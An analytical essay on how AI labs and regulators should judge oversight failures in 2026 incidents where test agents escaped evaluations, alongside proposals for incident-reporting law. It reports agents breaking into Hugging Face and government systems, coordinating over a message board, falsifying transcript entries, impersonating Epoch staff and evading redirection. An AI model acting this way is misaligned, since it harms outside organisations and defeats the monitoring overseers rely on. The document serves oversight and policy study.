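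Such a test would require the file and the responders' reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. He also interprets the events of May as a decision not to interfere, stop work or tell senior staff. OpenAI's report confirms that a team saw the activity, but the team may not have understood it. An investigator would have to ask its members what they thought the activity meant.

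The decision to resume on 7 July is easier to criticise. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of part of its infrastructure. To its credit, it had repaired the weakness it knew about, and the agents later escaped through a different one that nobody had known of. A competent manager who heard only about a software flaw might well have resumed once it was repaired, but would have had more reason to wait after hearing that the agents were cooperating. Responders had known about the message board since 27 June, but the leaders did not grasp its importance, so the fault seems to lie largely in how information moved through the company.

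According to OpenAI's report, the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Testing a model's full abilities may require switching off filters that block its answers, but OpenAI could still have used a monitor that only alerts staff, which need not affect the results.

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This does not settle whether a careful responder would have acted on them at the time. That may depend partly on what executives had already heard. According to a summary of a New York Times investigation, reproduced by the AI critic Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests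 had to move quickly to keep releases on schedule.

If that account is accurate, the executives cannot claim that nobody had raised the problem. A fair investigator would still want to see the other warnings they received that year, including any that proved wrong, because people remember the two that came true. But a reply that cites only the schedule is weak evidence that anyone weighed the risk.

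The harm belongs in a separate note, because none of the criticisms of the decisions up to 7 July depends on it. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained some credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and to a user of another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. It told Hugging Face and began containment on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July.

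### Outside investigators with a narrow task

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee to investigate, and they spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they cooperated, and whether the evaluation itself contributed. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

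The investigators agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. The period they reviewed began on 26 June, a month after an internal team had seen the message board. They therefore judged the events, mainly what the agents did, and not the oversight.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the investigators did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. He thinks it is still unclear what the company knew and when. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI chose both the investigators and what they could see.

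METR's investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators have less reason to worry, because they don't need an airline's invitation. In *9 seconds*, the newsletter writer mhsu2112 wants AI incident reviews to move towards the model of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Companies would first adopt common reporting practices, regulators could then expect independent reviews of severe incidents, and permanent investigation bodies might follow.

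A narrow review can still be valuable. METR found that the agents that joined in usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake, which gives every developer a reason to check for such tasks. OpenAI also gave the investigators more data when they pointed out gaps, and METR revised its account substantially as a result. But the investigators neither cleared OpenAI nor found against it, so the report should not be read as a verdict on the company's oversight.

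Even with a wider remit, the investigators would have had trouble with the evidence. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. At least 96 of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. METR noticed only small-scale falsification but could not rule out having missed other cases. Reconstructing what overseers saw requires accurate logs, so investigators of future incidents will need records that the agents cannot change.

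### The transcripts Anthropic missed

Someone has to find an incident before anyone can review it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

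The first search would have been just as incomplete if the missing transcripts had contained no incidents. Anthropic had to balance speed against coverage, and disclosing three incidents early was useful to the organisations affected. Whether the search was adequate depends on whether anyone checked its coverage, for example by reading a random sample of the runs it left out, and on how firmly the company presented the count as complete. Preparing material for METR, the outside reviewer, exposed the gap before METR had read any of it. METR's published findings would not show this benefit of outside review.

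Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is reassuring, but it is a small test, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

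The assessment is mainly about the models, but it also gives the organisational cause. One evaluation partner had built all four evaluations, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. To judge the oversight, an investigator would also ask who was supposed to check the connection, how often they checked it, and why the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

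### Minor effects and unacceptable conduct

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

He was right to separate the two judgements. But "unacceptable" could refer to the intrusion, the safeguards that failed to prevent it or the months before the government heard about it, and different people would be responsible for each. If OpenAI knew in June, someone decided not to tell the government, or nobody had the job of doing so. If the company found out only in September, the main failure was in monitoring. Reviewers could determine which happened from a dated record, but not from the size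 of the harm.

The label "minor" may also be provisional. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), Australia was conducting a forensic investigation after an agent had opened non-public files and written other files to an internal government server. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dated agents' attempts against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, to 20 and 21 June, though this may not have been the same intrusion.

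The company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating the activity against Australian and other organisations, using only public data. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that some records were erased or inaccessible, so they could not rule out that an agent had accessed sensitive data. If later evidence shows that one did, the estimate of harm should rise, but the grade for oversight need not change.

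AISI judged its oversight separately from the outcome when it reviewed its July test, in which Claude Mythos 5 had targeted a real developer's project. AISI counted 19 actions beyond the permitted limits, in 10 of 122 runs. In the review, published in October, AISI (2026) called the incident serious although it caused no real-world harm, and held that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This standard applies to the overseers, so a model's good behaviour cannot satisfy it. Scientific American reports that AISI had no purpose-built real-time monitoring for the evaluation, which would have been a weakness even if all 122 runs had gone as planned.

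### Grading the Trajectory Labs test

In October 2026, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs ran an alignment test in which AI agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. Trajectory published its own account, and *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises both. The two organisations published their accounts even though nothing had been stolen, which makes this a good case on which to grade oversight before considering harm.

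The record begins before the test, because the standard includes what Trajectory could reasonably have found out.

| Date in 2026 | What Trajectory knew or could have found out | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 9 September | OpenAI, METR and Anthropic had described test agents that broke into other organisations' systems. METR had linked the behaviour to impossible tasks. | It could use these accounts in planning its own test. |
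| October, before the events | The task was impossible, and the instructions told agents never to stop or give up. | It ran the test with the live website within the agents' reach. |
| October, during the events | Agents probed the live site and posed as Epoch employees. | It redirected them to a local copy of the site. |
| October, after the redirection | Agents recognised the copy and returned to the live site, twice. | The redirection failed both times. |
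| By 13 November | Trajectory had examined its own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. | It published them. |

Neely gives the order of the main events but not the day or hour of each, and the timing affects how to judge the staff's response. If staff knew about the first return to the live site before the second happened, they relied again on a measure that had just failed. If they learned of both returns only afterwards, the monitoring was at fault, rather than the response.

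Several precautions were available, and most were cheap compared with the risk of attacking another organisation's website.

| Precaution | Burden |
|---|---|
| Block the live website from the test environment | Some engineering work and perhaps a less realistic test |
| Ask Epoch for permission | A short delay and a possible refusal |
| Have someone watch the test with authority to stop it | Staff time for as long as it runs |
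| Name a deputy for the manager | Almost nothing |
| End the run when agents first leave the copy | The remaining results of that run |

Epoch afterwards proposed that evaluators should, at a minimum, obtain informed consent before a test, actively monitor it and report fully on it afterwards. An investigator should be wary of holding Trajectory to standards written in response to this incident. But a careful evaluator could have seen the danger without them, because the earlier incidents were public and an agent told never to give up on an impossible task has strong reason to try something else.

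Trajectory's best defence would be realism. These agents recognised the copy, so connecting them to a real website might produce better evidence about how they would behave in ordinary use. This is a reason to build a more convincing copy or to ask Epoch to take part, but it does not justify exposing Epoch to the agents without its agreement.

The peer test is more lenient toward the individuals. Anthropic's evaluation partner had also left agents connected to the internet, and AISI had also lacked live monitoring, so another competent evaluator might have planned the test similarly. The manager on medical leave did nothing wrong, since arranging cover is the company's job. The company has less excuse, because by October it could have learned from the others' mistakes.

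On this evidence, the grades would be:

- **Planning: unsound.** The agents could reach a real organisation's website while pursuing an impossible task, and the danger was foreseeable from public reports.
- **Supervision: unsound.** Oversight lapsed when one person was away. A log showing that a deputy was watching and had the power to stop the test would raise this grade.
- **Response: probably unsound.** The redirection failed twice. The grade depends on when staff learned of the first failure.
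- **Reporting: sound.** Trajectory described its own failures in detail, and Epoch's separate account gives readers something to check them against.

The short note on harm records that agents impersonated Epoch's employees and presumably took up some of its staff's time, but accessed no private data. If they had copied a database, Trajectory would have owed Epoch much more, but the four grades would have stayed the same unless the theft revealed another warning or a precaution that Trajectory had skipped. The note should also record whether Epoch's own defences kept the agents out, which would be to Epoch's credit, or the agents simply never came across anything private, which would be good luck for Trajectory.

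## Incident reporting and the near misses it leaves out

Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published their accounts voluntarily, although the agents had accessed no private data. A regulator who wants such accounts routinely must define which events companies have to report. American state laws on frontier AI mostly require a report only after someone has suffered serious harm. Under such a rule, careless oversight is reported only when it happens to lead to serious harm, so the evidence has an outcome bias before anyone judges the oversight.

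Suppose AI agents escape from test environments 200 times in a year and two of the escapes injure people. In both cases, staff had connected the test to the internet without a second person's approval. A regulator who receives only those two reports may well conclude that missing approvals cause disasters. But if staff skip the approval in 95% of all tests, both reports would mention a missing approval about 90% of the time by chance alone. The regulator also can't learn what kept the other 198 escapes from hurting anyone.

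### Four kinds of reportable incident

California's SB 53 already requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will do so from the beginning of 2027. All three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It covers four kinds of event:

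1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
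4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category.

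California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, but a shorter deadline doesn't require developers to report events outside the definition of an incident.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified

Arnold and Llerena tested the definition on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Nobody was hurt, so they ruled out the first three categories. The fourth requires three elements.

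The first is deception. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen answers, which may amount to deceiving the developer. But they may just have used every available means to solve the task, and public reports in July did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions.

The second element is that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so this element was arguably present.

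The third element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to establish. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do. They also think an incident with limited financial losses and no injuries is far less severe than the mass casualties the laws describe.

That last consideration makes the outcome matter again in the only category that doesn't require harm. The agents would have been just as able to escape and break in if the answers they wanted had been on a hospital's server. A regulator who infers a small risk from small losses credits the developer for the agents' choice of target.

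Arnold and Llerena also object that companies often need an investigation to find out whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident points to a greater danger. Reporting is supposed to produce that information, so it makes little sense to require that information before anyone has to report. For example, Mission Local reports that on 10 August an official of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR's finding that agents had falsified entries in their transcripts, which bears directly on deception, came out only later that month.

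The office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible, since the theft of an employee's laptop would reveal little about frontier models. But in this case the models themselves had broken through their developer's controls, and few incidents seem more important for a frontier AI regulator to study.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The absence of reports doesn't show whether companies are complying, because the threshold is so high that they will usually report nothing whether or not they comply.

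Even a report might not have helped much. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. To judge the oversight, the state would also need to know how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, and whether similar earlier incidents should have alerted the company.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company had opposed an earlier, stricter bill and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. OpenAI now wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

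The word "could" might extend the definition to attacks that failed through luck, but it would leave out the events of 5 July, because no third party was involved when agents took control of one of OpenAI's own internal services. The request also came in the last days of California's legislative session. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described the state's definition as narrow and reported that no breakout had clearly met it.

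### The EU's duty to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American one, since it includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment, as well as death, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But it too covers only events that led to one of these harms.

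OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, though Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the company had to. Serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches under Commission guidance, but that guidance is not binding. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. European officials had a report they could question, while California had none. That difference may be due as much to OpenAI's willingness to report as to the law.

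### Washington's demand and the voluntary practices

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and the rest in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

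Within a day, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts.

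On 15 October, the task force held its first formal meeting and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a reporting system. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

The next day, the federal government's standards institute (NIST), civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to test their monitors, preserve evidence, check containment before restarting an agent, and notify the government and anyone affected. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

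The definitions may matter more than the practices. A "control incident" occurs when an agent, without instruction from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or security measures. The definition applies whether or not the actions affect anyone outside the company. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, because the agent was then following the attacker's instructions.

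| Event in 2026 | State laws' "critical safety incident" | EU's "serious incident" | Agencies' "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal service | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to California | Disputed | Yes |
| An Anthropic model submits visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

An agent that escapes has caused a control incident whether it finds customer records or only an empty database. The agencies reserve the term "near-miss" for events that stop short of a control incident but create a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, such as an agent finding a way out of its sandbox but being stopped by a network filter. Luck can still affect how severe an incident is rated, because the agencies allow severity to depend partly on impact. A company that grades severity by damage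 alone, and investigates only the severe cases, will overlook failures that happened to do little damage, as the state laws do.

### Proposals for a wider duty

The research organisation GovAI had called for much of this a month earlier, but wanted it required by law. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

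Voluntary announcements can be slow. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach of Australia's Medicare portal before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

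GovAI's main proposal is to make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These reports would provide evidence sooner than serious harms do, as long as the officials who receive them don't treat near misses as successes.

GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither EU law nor the state laws require them, and when OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, the three organisations agreed on which questions to leave out. Mandatory investigations would cover the worst near misses only if "serious" refers to what could have happened. One workable test is how many safeguards were left between the agent and serious harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a permanent independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

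Three other recommendations cover what happens after a report. Developers would have to preserve specified data. Authorities would check that developers had made their planned repairs and make sure other companies learned from the failure. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, since a company that finds an unknown agent in its systems may not know whom to contact. Its remaining recommendation is to test safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

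### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation has had a safe harbour for people who report near misses since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

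The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports under the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member who sees or makes a mistake sends NASA a description. Experienced pilots and controllers read it and may phone the reporter for details. If they find an urgent hazard, such as a misleading runway sign, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can keep it as proof of having filed the report. Many of the anonymised accounts go into a public database.

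The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, the person had no violation in the previous five years, and they submitted the report within ten days.

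The reports are good evidence of how things go wrong. A hundred accounts of crews who confused two similar radio call signs can show what the crews heard, what was distracting them and how they noticed the mistake. But the reports aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen. Reporting is voluntary, and people who fear a penalty have an extra reason to send a report.

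An AI version could let engineers and reviewers report near misses that their managers would rather ignore. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are thousands of airline crews and only a few frontier laboratories. An account of an escape by an unreleased model might identify the company even without its name. The body that receives the reports could publish combined findings from several companies instead of individual accounts.

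Who receives the reports matters too. Michael's reporting system belongs to a task force whose leaders warned in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. Engineers may hesitate to report to the task force for the same reason pilots hesitated to report to the FAA.

### Safe harbours and careless firms

A candid incident report may explain what engineers knew and which safeguards failed. Hoefer notes that this information is useful to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but also to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A safe harbour reduces that disadvantage.

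A safe harbour for reporting incidents can also protect carelessness. If a developer can escape every penalty by filing a report, it has less reason to pay for a better sandbox. Aviation limits this problem by denying protection to deliberate violations and repeat offenders. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests combining protection for companies that take part with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A safe harbour can also cover only regulatory penalties, so that people whose data leaked can still sue for compensation.

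Deadlines need similar care. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. If the deadline runs from detection, Anthropic acted promptly, and the assessment would leave out most of the delay. A developer with poor monitoring would then benefit from rarely detecting anything. Aviation's ten-day deadline runs from when the person knew or should have known of the violation. An AI law could use the same rule, which would also match the standard for sound oversight.

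In November, the White House moved towards a safe harbour. Task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months to encourage companies to report critical incidents, according to an unnamed official quoted in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Eastland calls this a turnaround from the threats of October. Its effect will depend on the conditions that agencies attach. Agencies may learn a great deal if they waive penalties only for companies that report promptly and repair the fault. Waiving penalties for everyone would give companies no new reason to report, because those that stayed silent would benefit equally.

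### Too many reports and unclear definitions

A broad duty to report could overwhelm officials with trivial incidents. Anthropic's search for past incidents produced 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, more than any agency could study. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, therefore treats how to sort incident information as one of the choices California has to make early. It also urges the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

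Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields or failures of safety measures. Companies could send a simple notice at first and add details after dealing with the emergency, and they could cover less urgent matters in periodic reports. Once officials understand a kind of event, companies could stop reporting every instance. A regulator could still ask for a random sample of the minor cases, to check that companies are not labelling serious ones as minor.

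Companies also need to know what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition, but found that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Anthropic and Microsoft have told NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The definitions published in October address this gap, but two companies could still disagree about which actions are "significant". Worked examples would help, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the institute's incident response guidelines as future work.

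If only developers have to report incidents, some will go unreported. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers often can't observe what happens with models that anyone can download and run, so reporting should extend to the businesses that build on and deploy them. They also think the RAISE Act gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reporting less burdensome.

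### Counts that rise as reporting improves

A laboratory that looks harder for near misses will find more of them. Suppose it has 40 in one year and reports a quarter, or 10. It then improves its safeguards and its monitoring, and the next year it has 30 and reports 80%, or 24. The reported count has more than doubled while the true number has fallen by a quarter. A regulator who ranks laboratories by their reported counts would penalise this one for improving and encourage other laboratories to look less carefully.

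Near misses discovered by outsiders can help estimate what share a laboratory reports. Suppose independent researchers find 10 of the laboratory's near misses in the second year without using its reports, and 8 of the 10 are among the 24 it reported. The laboratory then seems to report about 80% of its near misses, which implies a total of 24 ÷ 0.8, or 30. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

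The estimate assumes that the laboratory is no more likely to report a near miss that outsiders find than any other. But conspicuous events are easier for both the laboratory and outsiders to notice, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Outsiders are also unlikely to discover an agent that never left the laboratory's own systems. An auditor could test how often the laboratory records those events by staging harmless escapes without warning the monitoring staff and counting how many appear in the incident log.
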